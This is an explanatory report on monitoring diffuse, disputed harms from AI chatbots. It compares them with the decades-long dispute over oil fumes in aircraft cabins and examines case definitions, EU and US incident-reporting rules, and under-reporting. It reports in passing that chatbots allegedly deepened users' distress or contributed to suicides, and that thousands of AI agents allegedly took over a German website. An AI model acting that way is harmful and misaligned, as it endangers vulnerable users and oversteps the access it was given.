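# Detecting diffuse, contested harms from deployed AI when causation is disputed

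## Diffuse harms, disputed causes and the example of aircraft cabin air

A diffuse harm is spread over many people or occasions, where each instance is small or ambiguous and the total matters more than any one case. Some of the harms people attribute to AI systems are diffuse. For example, a chatbot may give slightly wrong advice or become a bad habit, and the user may not notice the harm or may have several other explanations for it. Investigators first have to establish whether any harm occurred, whereas accident investigators can start from a wreck.

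Diffuse harms are worth detecting because they can affect many people even when each doctor sees very few cases. If a chatbot has a billion weekly users and harms one in every 100,000 of them each week, it harms 10,000 people a week, or about half a million a year. Yet a family doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would see roughly one case a year and have no particular reason to connect it with software. Suppose also that the harm is a bout of sleeplessness, and that one person in 1,000 has such a bout in an ordinary week anyway. Then a million users would sleep badly each week for other reasons, and the 10,000 cases caused by the chatbot would raise that number by one per cent.

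Those numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 disclosure by OpenAI that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The paper gives roughly 850 million weekly ChatGPT users for December 2025, and 0.15% of that is nearly 1.3 million people a week. The figure counts people in distress who talk to the chatbot, but doesn't show how many of them came away worse or better. Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap, because they draw on news coverage, which, as the same paper notes, favours acute and dramatic events over chronic and diffuse ones.

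Three suspected AI harms fit the definition, and the cause of each is open to dispute:

- Chatbots may deepen a user's distress, delusion or dependence. Lawsuits over several suicides allege that chatbots contributed, but people already in trouble may be the likeliest to confide in one at length, so the distress may have come first.
- Chatbots make small errors in everyday advice, about a medicine, say, or a tax form. The user may have acted on something else entirely, or might have found worse advice elsewhere.
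- People who rely on AI for a task may lose the skill of doing it themselves. Skills fade with disuse whatever the reason, and hardly anyone measures them beforehand.

### General and specific causation

People arguing about causation often confuse two questions: whether an exposure can cause a type of harm (general causation) and whether it caused the harm in a particular person (specific causation).

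In the dispute over aircraft cabin air, crews have complained for decades that fumes from engine oil make them ill. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on Aircraft Cabin Air Quality* (2024) considered the general question of whether chemicals found in cabin air could cause illness. It expressly did not try to identify what had made any crew member ill. In *‘I thought I was going to die’* (2026), The Irish Times reported a specific claim by a former Aer Lingus captain that one flight left him with a brain injury. He also claims that the airline sacked him for blowing the whistle on fumes.

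Establishing whether something can cause a harm may do little to establish whether it harmed a particular person, and vice versa. In the sleeplessness example, 1,010,000 people sleep badly in a given week, and the chatbot caused 10,000 of those cases. Even if researchers proved general causation beyond doubt, the chance that the chatbot caused any one person's bad week would still be about one per cent, unless something in that person's history set the case apart. Similarly, a committee may be right that the concentrations measured in aircraft are harmless, even if a failed seal hurt somebody on a flight where nobody measured the air. According to an explainer in The Conversation, a former flight attendant in Australia won compensation in 2010 for damage to her airways from chemicals on board. The award concerned one person's airways, so it doesn't settle whether cabin air causes the neurological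 illness that other crew members describe.

"No evidence of harm" is ambiguous for a similar reason. It can mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, or that hardly anyone looked. Only the first is evidence of no harm, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the harm if it existed. The UK government commissioned Cranfield University to measure the air on 100 flights. The levels were reassuring, but no fume event occurred on any of them. If such events happen on one flight in 2,000, a figure The Conversation takes from the Committee on Toxicity (other estimates differ widely), a sample of 100 flights had about a 95% chance of including none. The researchers would have needed about 6,000 flights for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The study therefore provides good evidence about normal flights but almost none about flights with fume events. In 2024 the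 Committee on Toxicity acknowledged the same gap in the wider literature, where most published measurements describe background levels and data on short peaks remain scarce.

### How oil reaches the cabin

At cruising height the outside air is too thin and too cold to breathe, so an airliner has to compress and warm it first. Jet engines already compress air, and in the 1950s manufacturers began to take some of it from the compressor, before the point where fuel burns, and pipe it through air conditioners into the cabin. This air is called bleed air, and on the ground it often comes from the auxiliary power unit, a smaller engine usually in the tail. According to *Health consequences of exposure to aircraft contaminated air and fume events* (Burdon, Budnik and colleagues, 2023), every modern commercial jet except the Boeing 787 uses this system, and the engine air is not filtered on its way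 in. One of the paper's sixteen authors is a spokesperson for a campaign organisation, the Global Cabin Air Quality Executive. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Cabin Air Quality* puts the mix at about half bleed air and half recirculated cabin air. Most US airliners have high-efficiency particle filters, but these filter only the recirculated half.

The engine's shaft turns on oiled bearings, and seals that depend on air pressure keep most of the oil in. Burdon and colleagues describe a low background leakage in ordinary running, with further small leaks when engine power or the air supply changes. A failed bearing or seal, or an overfilled oil reservoir, can let through much more. Hydraulic fluid also gets into the air supply, for instance when a line bursts and the auxiliary power unit sucks in the spill. A fume event is an episode in which oil, hydraulic fluid or their breakdown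 products enter the cabin air. Some events produce a smell and a few produce visible haze. The background leakage typically produces neither, so people don't report it.

About 3% of a typical engine oil is organophosphates, a chemical family that also includes pesticides and nerve agents. The best-studied one in the oil is tricresyl phosphate, or TCP, which protects metal parts from wear. Nobody disputes that TCP can damage nerves. *Xenobiotic Hazards in Aircraft Cabin Air* recounts how it partly crippled tens of thousands of people in the United States who swallowed it without knowing it during Prohibition. The dispute is about whether TCP does harm when people inhale trace amounts of it in a mixture that heat has broken down into hundreds of other compounds, including acids that smell of dirty socks.

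Crews most often report irritated eyes and throats, headaches, dizziness, fatigue, confusion and trouble concentrating. Medical records reviewed after exposures also show memory problems, unsteady gait, anxiety, disturbed sleep and depression, according to *Cognitive impairment and associated loss in brain white microstructure in aircrew members*. Some researchers and campaigners call the long-term illness "aerotoxic syndrome", which is not an established diagnosis. Nearly all of these symptoms have common causes unrelated to oil, and shift work across time zones would explain several.

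Passengers on the same flights seldom need medical care, while crew members often do. Burdon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that thousands of hours of low-level exposure leave crews more vulnerable to a sudden dose. The difference could also reflect reporting, since crews have a channel for it and most passengers don't. Crews also know what the smell may mean, so they could be experiencing a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm causes real symptoms.

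Measuring the air during a suspected fume event would greatly narrow the dispute, but airliners generally carry no instrument that can do this. Crews rely instead on smell, which is unreliable. A Wall Street Journal explainer, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, notes that most smells in the FAA's reports did not qualify as fume events in the Journal's analysis; the sources included burning muffins. In July 2026 an American Airlines flight from Rome diverted to Dublin after an odour, and medics evaluated several crew members and a passenger. *American Airlines flight diverted after mystery odor reportedly sickens crew* (Chu, 2026) reports that the source was an oven. Crews can also fail to smell oil that is present. In *Flight crew have the right to breathe safe air at work*, the transport workers' federation ITF objects to a new low-odour oil for auxiliary power units because crews will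 report fewer events simply because they smell less.

The Journal's explainer cites industry lobbying as a reason aircraft lack sensors for contaminated air. It is also technically difficult to decide what a sensor should detect. Fox and Jones (2025), in *Aircraft Air Quality and Bleed Air Contamination Detection*, injected oil and hydraulic fluid into the bleed air of a Boeing 747 on the ground. Carbon monoxide, an obvious candidate, was useless as a marker because the oil produced too little of it. Ultrafine particles rose sharply, but they formed only as the air cooled, so a particle counter in the hot duct would have missed them. Spectrometers, which can tell one chemical from another, worked best. Blood tests after landing are a poor substitute for sensors. Burdon and colleagues want samples for the standard enzyme tests taken within a day or two, and even then they don't expect a fume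 event to produce a measurable change.

### The dispute from the 1950s to 2026

Crews, their unions and campaign groups say that contaminated air injures people and that officials have been slow to investigate. Manufacturers and airlines reply that the air meets health and safety standards. Boeing told CBS News, for *Fume incidents on airplanes raise health concerns for passengers, crew members*, that research repeatedly finds contaminant levels to be generally low. Regulators certify the aircraft and collect incident reports. The FAA considers cabin air as good as or better than the air in offices and homes. Expert committees review the evidence when governments ask them to.

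- 1950s: The first descriptions come from military aircraft, at about the time when synthetic jet oils arrive.
- 1977: A 34-year-old military navigator falls acutely ill after inhaling oil from contaminated bleed air. The campaign group AOPIS cites the case in its *Select Committee on Science and Technology Written Evidence*, along with industry documents on oil leaks, dated between 1981 and 1990. In one from 1990, British Aerospace tells airlines that operators are reporting more hot oil smells.
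- 1999: Two pilots become temporarily incapacitated while descending towards Malmö, Sweden. Investigators blame "probably polluted cabin air".
- 1999–2000: Crew members at Ansett, an Australian airline, complain of oil odours in the BAe 146, a British regional jet. A Senate committee investigates and publishes the Australian Senate's *Air safety and cabin air quality in the BAe 146 aircraft* (2000). It concludes that oil fumes have threatened flight safety, as FlightGlobal later summarised. In 2000 the term "aerotoxic syndrome" first appears in print.
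- 2004: The UK CAA, the British regulator, names engine oil fumes as the most likely cause of a series of incidents. Its research concerns pilots' ability to fly and land safely.
- 2007–2024: The Committee on Toxicity reviews the evidence three times, moving from a "plausible" association with acute symptoms to the view that harm at reported levels is unlikely.
- 2012–2024: The US Congress orders research on bleed air in three successive aviation laws.
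- 2026: The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, take comments until February on the provisional members of a new committee on fume events. In August three senators introduce the U.S. Senate's *Cabin Air Safety Act of 2026* (2026), which would require sensors and has the backing of pilots' and flight attendants' unions.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Cabin air and AI chatbots share features that make diffuse harms hard to establish. Both expose very large numbers of people, so a tiny risk per flight or per conversation can add up to many injuries. The symptoms are vague and common. The operators also hold much of the evidence. Airlines keep the maintenance records, and AI companies keep the conversations and user counts. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most types of AI harm there are no public figures on how many people use a given system, so they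 based their estimates for chatbots on surveys, web traffic and what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

The first difference between the cases is that exposure is much easier to establish for AI. An AI company can reread a conversation if it kept the log, whereas nobody can go back and sample the air over Malmö in 1999. The cause of any harm remains in doubt, because the log stops when the user closes the application and can't show how the same person would have fared without the AI.

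AI models also change far faster than aircraft. Airliners have drawn cabin air from their engines since the 1950s, so a slow study of bleed air still applies to aircraft in service when it is published. Mengesha and colleagues estimate, from OpenAI's figures and some simplifying assumptions, that ChatGPT's default model gave desirable answers in about 40% of conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October. By that autumn, a study begun in the spring would have described a product most users no longer had. Faster change also means that an AI company can fix a fault in weeks, while an airline might need years to refit a fleet.

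The last difference is that AI has no equivalent of TCP. A toxicologist can measure a chemical, compare the dose with a safety limit and look for traces in the body. Burdon and colleagues object that limits set for single substances on the ground may not hold for a heated mixture at altitude, but cabin air still contains substances that can be tested. A chatbot's reply has no fixed dose, because the same sentence may comfort one reader and reinforce another's delusion. In some of the suicide cases now before the courts, the exchanges ran to thousands of messages.

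## What counts as a reportable case

A monitoring system can find only the harms that its case definition covers. This definition is the rule for deciding which events count as instances of the harm. If it is too narrow, real cases never enter the data and nobody can recover them later. If it is too broad, real cases are hard to find among unrelated events.

### Defining a fume event

The cabin air dispute has no agreed case definition. US airlines must report fume events to the FAA, but the term has no exact definition, according to *Airplane Cabin Fumes*, a note by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. In September 2025, members of Congress urged the FAA to speed up work on a standard reporting system for airline employees.

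An airline could count an event when somebody smells something, when smoke or haze is visible, when people feel ill, or when engineers confirm a leak. The table applies each rule to four invented flights.

| Flight | Odour | Smoke or haze | Symptoms | Confirmed leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A muffin burns in the oven and the cabin smells of it | Yes | No | No | No |
| The cabin smells of dirty socks, two crew members get headaches, and engineers find no fault | Yes | No | Yes | No |
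| A seal leaks a little low-odour oil, nobody notices, and engineers find the leak weeks later | No | No | No | Yes |
| A seal fails, a smelly haze fills the cabin and several people feel ill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Events counted** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **2** |

Counting flights with symptoms gives two cases, and so does counting flights with confirmed leaks, but only the last flight is in both counts. Two airlines could therefore publish the same figure for largely different events.

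Each rule also biases the count differently. Counting odours includes unrelated smells, such as the muffin's. Counting smoke would miss most events, which usually involve only a smell, according to CASA's *Management of smoke and fume events* (2026), a circular from the Australian aviation regulator. Counting confirmed leaks makes the total depend on how thoroughly engineers look for them. Counting symptoms is the worst choice for studying causation, because fume events will always appear to make people ill if they are counted only when somebody falls ill.

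Different definitions may explain part of the wide spread in estimates. Shook, Hardy & Bacon cite a 2015 FAA review that gave 2.7 to 33 events per million departures. The Committee on Toxicity's figure of one flight in 2,000 comes to 500 per million.

Australia's February 2026 circular doesn't settle what counts as a fume event. It defines smoke, and it defines fumes as gases that people can smell but not see, but its list of definitions has no entry for "fume event". The background section uses the term for oil or hydraulic fluid in the air supply, including long exposure to low concentrations. Later passages also cover fumes from baggage, galley equipment and cleaning products. The circular treats fumes and odours as the same thing, but it also warns crews that symptoms may be the only sign of an event.

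CASA's sample report form is more useful than its definitions. The person reporting ticks separate boxes for the type and strength of the smell, any smoke, the symptoms of crew and passengers, and whether maintenance found a fault. An analyst can then apply whichever definition suits the question, and can count old events again if the definition changes. Earlier Australian reports often lacked the detail for this. In 2014 Australia's transport safety bureau found that it couldn't identify the source of the fumes from many of them. CASA also wants crews to report minor and brief events and not to dismiss smells that keep coming back, but the form can't capture a leak that nobody notices.

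For AI, Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the case definition as a question with four blanks: "Among [subjects] with [opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] occur in [period]?" Their worked example covers conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asks in how many of these each year a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. This definition counts what the chatbot did rather than harm to users, so an analyst can apply it without first deciding whether the chatbot caused anyone's death.

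A definition also has to specify what counts as one case. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found 12 entries for 2025 that matched their question. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Depending on how the researchers counted, the 12 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm.

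### One minor harm under the AI rules

Take again the imaginary chatbot that gives 10,000 people a week a bout of sleeplessness, and suppose its developer suspects as much. None of the main AI laws would oblige the developer to tell a regulator. (Some US states have separate laws on companion chatbots.)

| Rule | What triggers a report | Must anyone report the sleeplessness? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | No |
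| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Nothing: companies monitor their own high-risk systems | No |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, a security breach or loss of control | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | No |
| OECD definitions | Nothing: they are voluntary | No, though it would arguably count as an incident |

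The EU AI Act has the broadest definition of the laws in the table. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

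Sleeplessness would have to count as serious harm to health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, and psychological disease that interferes with day-to-day functioning. It also lists temporary impairment of a body function, which a lawyer could argue includes a run of bad nights. A footnote adds that judgements of seriousness should generally consider the scale of the harm, so a regulator might try to treat 10,000 bad nights together as serious. However, the definition refers to "a person's health", and the Commission gives no example of minor injuries adding up to a serious incident.

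The Act has a category for harm spread across several countries, called a widespread infringement. It covers unlawful practices that damage collective interests, and public health is one of the Commission's examples. But in the Commission's reading, a company has to report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident, so minor harms don't have to be reported under this category either.

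The Commission treats discrimination differently. It wants reports of rights violations that are significant and large in scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. Each refusal might be a modest loss that the applicant never traces to an algorithm, but the pattern is reportable. The Act can therefore cover diffuse harm, but the draft guidance explicitly does so only for violations of rights.

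Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products or in listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A general chatbot is not normally one of these. The reporting duty hasn't started yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the chapter that establishes which systems are high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

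Article 72 is better suited to small harms, because it requires providers (roughly, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to keep collecting and analysing data on high-risk systems in use. A provider that looked for sleeplessness could find it this way. But each provider writes its own monitoring plan, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes no method of analysis. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, but providers won't have to follow either.

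Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models behind popular chatbots to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Two recent cases suggest that the reporting threshold is unclear. OpenAI filed a report after thousands of its AI agents allegedly took over a German website in May 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the event didn't clearly meet the legal definition, since nobody died and the site was a dormant wiki. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

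Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, also points to near misses in the EU's code of practice for these models. Companies that sign the code, as OpenAI did in 2025, must consider near misses when they reassess systemic risks, but have to report only serious incidents. Because the code is limited to systemic risks, a company could follow it without examining effects on its users' sleep.

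The two US state laws are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues note that the laws apply to only a handful of frontier developers and don't require anyone to publish the reports. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The single-incident requirement excludes diffuse harm, however large the total. A chatbot that contributed to 100 deaths a year in 100 separate conversations would not meet the threshold.

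*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the governor's request before the law passed, recommended a broader reporting system to monitor the effects of AI after release. It also said that thresholds should depend on a policy's goal, and suggested the number of users as one possible measure. A threshold of 50 casualties makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but it leaves the more ordinary effects of AI unmonitored.

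The OECD's definitions fit diffuse harm best. As the European Commission quotes them, an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to the health of groups of people. The harm need not be serious, and the OECD defines serious incidents separately. An event that is only potentially harmful is an AI hazard. The 10,000 bad nights could count as an incident, and an update likely to cause them could count as a hazard. But the definitions are for classifying events and don't require anyone to report them.

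China is a partial exception to this pattern. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a 2023 regulation that requires AI services to give users a channel for reporting problems. A sleepless user could complain through it, but the company only has to report illegal content to the government, so the complaint would probably go no further.

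### How likely the causal link must be

Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's draft guidance explains this as a "but for" test, under which an incident is causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The draft excludes harm that results from users' "wrong, unexpected use", and a chatbot company might invoke this exclusion if a customer had talked to its chatbot all night.

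Such a test can miss a great deal of harm when applied to one case at a time. Suppose users of a product suffer some problem at R times the ordinary rate, and nothing distinguishes the cases the product caused from the rest. The chance that the product caused any particular case is then (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only if R is greater than 2. In the sleeplessness example, the chance is only about 1%. Even if the chatbot raised the rate by 90%, causing 900,000 cases a week on top of the usual million, the chance for each person would be only 47%. If "reasonable likelihood" means more likely than not, the company would have nothing to report. The Commission's wording allows a lower standard but doesn't specify one.

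In drug monitoring, a doctor can report a suspected reaction without showing that the drug caused it. The US vaccine system, VAERS, takes reports from anyone, including people who aren't sure that the vaccine was responsible. Many reports will therefore describe coincidences. If everyone in the original example who slept badly filed a report, almost none of the reports would be related to the chatbot.

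Suspicion is still the better standard for diffuse harms. Analysts can later discount coincidental reports by comparing the number of reports with the number expected by chance, but they can't analyze cases that nobody filed. A causal test at filing also requires someone to judge whether the AI caused the harm before the reports can help answer that question, and under Article 73 the company whose product is under suspicion makes that judgment first.

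### The cost of a high or low threshold

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and derived seven choices that the designer of an AI system has to make:

- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights;
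- how far a danger must have developed before it is reportable;
- whether reporting is mandatory;
- whether reporters can remain anonymous;
- what the recipient does with a report.

Case definitions mostly concern the fourth choice. The paper distinguishes a hazard (a flaw in the system), a situation (the flaw meets the outside world), a near miss and a harm event. A bad night's sleep and a death both count as harm events. None of the seven choices covers frequency, the most important factor for a diffuse harm.

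If only major harm is reportable, most of the information is lost. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and the rest caused none.

A vague threshold can be as bad, because companies will interpret it in their own favour. When US rules left unclear which safety defects carmakers had to disclose, manufacturers denied that defects existed or were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the fault it had disputed. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

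A low threshold risks overwhelming the people who read the reports. The European Commission defends its focus on serious incidents for this reason, saying it filters out reports that authorities don't need to act on. The usual compromise is to require reports of severe harm and accept voluntary reports of everything else. Voluntary reporting works for near misses that a trained pilot or nurse would recognise, but it is less promising for a chatbot user who has slept badly and has no reason to suspect the chatbot.

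### Trend reporting for minor harms

EU law already has a way to cover frequent minor harms without flooding the regulator with reports. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious, or of expected side effects. This applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks to health or safety. The manufacturer compares the number of incidents with the number it predicted in the device's technical documentation. It must set out its statistical method and observation period beforehand in its surveillance plan. Authorities can then make their own assessment and require the manufacturer to act.

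Suppose a company expects 400 complaints of sleeplessness a month. Chance would typically move that figure by about 20 in either direction (the square root of 400). A month with 460 complaints would stand out, and the company would send one report about the trend instead of 460 about individuals. It would not have to decide which of the 460 people its product had harmed. A 5% rise, to 420, would look like ordinary variation in any one month. But if the rise lasted a year, it would add 240 complaints to the expected 4,800, which chance would typically move by only about 70, so the increase would be hard to dismiss. The manufacturer chooses the period of observation, which largely determines how small a harm the rule can detect.

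Article 88 has other weaknesses. It responds to increases, so a harm that has been present at a steady rate since the product's launch may never trigger it. The background leakage of oil into aircraft cabins, which has occurred for as long as planes have used bleed air, would probably have gone unreported under such a rule. A manufacturer that predicts many minor incidents can also have more of them before it must report. It is hard to judge from outside how well the rule works in practice. When it took effect in May 2021, the EU database meant to receive the reports was not ready, and manufacturers had to deal with national authorities instead.

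The AI Act has no equivalent, and neither do the laws in California and New York. Article 72 comes nearest, since a provider that monitors its system properly should notice a rise in minor harms, but the provider doesn't have to report the rise unless a serious incident is involved. The exception is AI products that are medical devices, because the Medical Device Regulation also applies to them. A company that sells an AI sleep therapist as a medical device in the EU must watch for a significant rise in minor side effects and report it. The developer of a general chatbot has no such duty, even if far more people ask the chatbot for help with their sleep.

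## Why most cases are never reported

Even a good case definition catches only the cases that somebody reports. Most monitoring of fume events and AI harms is passive surveillance, which means waiting for people or companies to send in reports. A case then has to get through five steps before anyone counts it:

1. Somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. That person suspects the right cause.
3. They know where to report it.
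4. They are willing to report it.
5. Whoever receives the report passes it on to the body that keeps the count.

The reporting rate is the share of real cases that reach the body collecting reports. It is calculated by multiplying the shares of cases that survive each step. If there are five steps and 60% of cases survive each one, the reporting rate is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 8%. About 92 of every 100 cases are then never reported, even though each step loses only 40% of the cases that reach it.

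Improving one step raises the reporting rate only a little. If everybody knew where to report, the rate would rise from 8% to 13%. But one very weak step is enough to make the count far too low. If only 1% of people suspect the right cause, the rate can't exceed 1%, however good the report form is.

An incident is more likely to be reported when several people witness it, but a chatbot user is usually the only witness. If each of six airline crew members had an independent 8% chance of getting a report through, at least one would succeed about 39% of the time. The actual benefit is smaller because crew members share a manual, a manager and an airline that may not pass reports on, so when one fails to get a report through, the others tend to fail too.

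### The survey of Boeing 757 pilots

In 2001 the British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) suspected that its members smelled fumes far more often than they reported them. That October it sent questionnaires to 600 members who flew Boeing 737s, Boeing 757s or Airbus A320s for one British airline. *A survey of health symptoms in BALPA Boeing 757 pilots* (Michaelis, 2003) analysed the 106 replies, nearly all from 757 pilots.

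Ninety-three pilots who recalled smoke or fumes on the Boeing 757 estimated a combined total of at least 1,667 events, and most of the pilots blamed oil. They had filed air safety reports on only 61 of these events (3.7%). The airline decided whether to forward each report to the regulator, unless the captain had ticked a box on the form. *Aircraft Air Quality Malfunction Incidents* (Winder and Michaelis, 2005) lists 47 reports of fumes on the 757 between 1998 and 2004 that were missing from the regulator's database.

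About 90% of the pilots had not seen a doctor after an event, and the questionnaire asked them why. Some answered that fumes were part of the job on the 757, or so common that they would have to see the company doctor on every tour. One was unwilling to risk their licence. These motives could plausibly also discourage pilots from filing a written report, but Michaelis doesn't give their reasons for not filing one.

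The pilots' free comments are more direct evidence about reporting. One pilot who regularly reported fumes felt that engineers no longer took the reports seriously because they came from a "regular complainer". Another had reported fumes and heard that nothing would be done unless the crew used oxygen. Ninety-six of the respondents said they hadn't used oxygen.

The estimate of 1,667 events is weak. Only 18% of the pilots replied, and those who often smelled fumes had the most reason to. Respondents relied on memory, in some cases over decades of flying, and two pilots from the same flight could both have counted the same event. The union also had an interest in the result. It told members that recording every event would strengthen its position in arguments with airlines.

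The low reporting rate is harder to dismiss. Even if the pilots had remembered three times as many events as occurred, the 61 reports would cover only 11% of the real events. Self-selection may also have inflated the rate, because pilots who answer a questionnaire about fumes are probably more willing to report them. But the official procedure called for a safety report only if the pilot felt that an incident was more than transient. Some events lasted seconds, so pilots who only noted them in the maintenance log were following the rules.

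Medicine has similar reporting rates. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. A median of 94% had not, and half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. These figures are more reliable than the pilots' because they don't depend on anyone's memory of how many events occurred.

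Doctors did not reliably report serious reactions either. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. Many of the obstacles to reporting lie in what health professionals know and believe about it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found this knowledge and these beliefs to be strongly linked to under-reporting.

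If 6% of cases are reported, multiplying every count by 17 gives the right totals only if every kind of case is reported at the same rate. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital records for 20 types of drug reaction. The number of reports ranged from none for some types to 30% more than the number of hospital episodes for others, so a single correction factor would have been badly wrong for many of them.

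### Reports that stop at the employer

In Germany, the number of fume events recorded for 2019 varied widely depending on who was counting. Crew members sent 524 reports to the insurer that covers workplace accidents in transport. The federal accident investigators counted 133 events and the aviation authority 66, according to *Underreporting Fume Events*, a page on the campaigning website ansTageslicht, which is also the source for the insurer's figure. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the authority counted oil smells while the investigators counted smoke and smells of any kind. Several people may also have reported the same flight to the insurer.

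Deutscher Bundestag's *Fume Events und aerotoxisches Syndrom in der zivilen Luftfahrt* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, notes that the reporting rules never mention fume events. This gives airlines some discretion over what they pass on when the only evidence is what the crew perceived.

In December 2025, somebody used a confidential reporting scheme in Australia to accuse an airline of making cabin fumes harder to report. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Part 121 operator cabin air quality event management* includes the complaint and the airline's reply, without names.

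| Complaint | Airline's reply |
|---|---|
| The airline withdrew a checklist that prompted cabin crew to record details of an event | Engineers never used the checklist for troubleshooting and rely on forms from the flight crew |
| The airline's manual classes a "dirty socks" smell as not noxious, so crew will ignore a sign of oil | The definition follows industry guidance and manufacturers' documents |
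| Only the captain and the cabin supervisor now have to report, even if neither was in the affected part of the cabin | Reporting remains robust (the airline doesn't address the point directly) |
| After one event, crew members faced questions such as "who is the 'sick' crew member?" | A review found no evidence of punitive behaviour |

CASA, the aviation regulator, called the concern valid. It did a desk review, found no breach of the rules, and said it would use the information when overseeing the airline.

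The airline agrees that it withdrew the checklist and that it treats the smell as harmless, though an outsider can't tell who is right about the treatment of the crew. It defends withdrawing the checklist only on engineering grounds, but a form that doesn't help an engineer find a leak may still be the best record of who felt ill, when, and where they were in the cabin. Treating the smell as harmless affects reporting even earlier, because crew members who follow the manual may smell oil and conclude that there is nothing to report.

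Fear of losing a job can also stop people from reporting. The former Aer Lingus captain who blames a flight for his brain injury took his whistleblowing claim to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission. The airline had sacked him after he ran what he called an awareness campaign on social media (The Irish Times, *Aer Lingus pilot says ‘subterfuge’ on safety report*, 2026). Aer Lingus denies that it put crew or passengers at risk (Corry, *Aer Lingus pilot describes ‘feeling like criminal’ during WRC hearing*, 2026). Colleagues who follow the case may become more reluctant to report fumes, whichever side wins.

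### Removing the smell but not the oil

Reports of a harm can fall even when the harm hasn't changed, if people lose the sign that lets them notice it. Unions fear this will happen with Eastman Turbo Oil 2330 (ETO 2330), a new low-odour oil that the US chemical company Eastman makes for auxiliary power units.

Ordinary jet oil smells because heat and water break down its ester base into fatty acids. One of these acids smells like rancid cheese, and people can detect it at two parts per billion. In *Passing The Smell Test*, Lutton, a technology manager at Eastman, explains that the company's new oil has longer carbon chains and so forms bigger molecules. These smell less offensive, and people can detect them only at higher concentrations. The new oil smells more like old olive oil than dirty socks.

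The Global Cabin Air Quality Executive (GCAQE), which represents more than 30 unions and associations, objects that crew members' noses are the only sensors on board. GCAQE's *Major developments to prevent exposure to toxic oil fumes on aircraft* (2025) contrasts the low-odour oil with a French company's plan for an oil with less toxic additives. In August 2026 the ITF called on aviation and labour authorities to investigate ETO 2330 and review its effects on workers' health.

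Eastman presents the smell mainly as a commercial problem. On its *Turbo Oil 2330* product page, the company acknowledges that oil can leak and may enter the cabin air, and describes the consequences as grounded aircraft, costly investigations and dissatisfied passengers. Lutton says that oil odours aren't hazardous. If they are, the new oil removes a warning as well as a nuisance.

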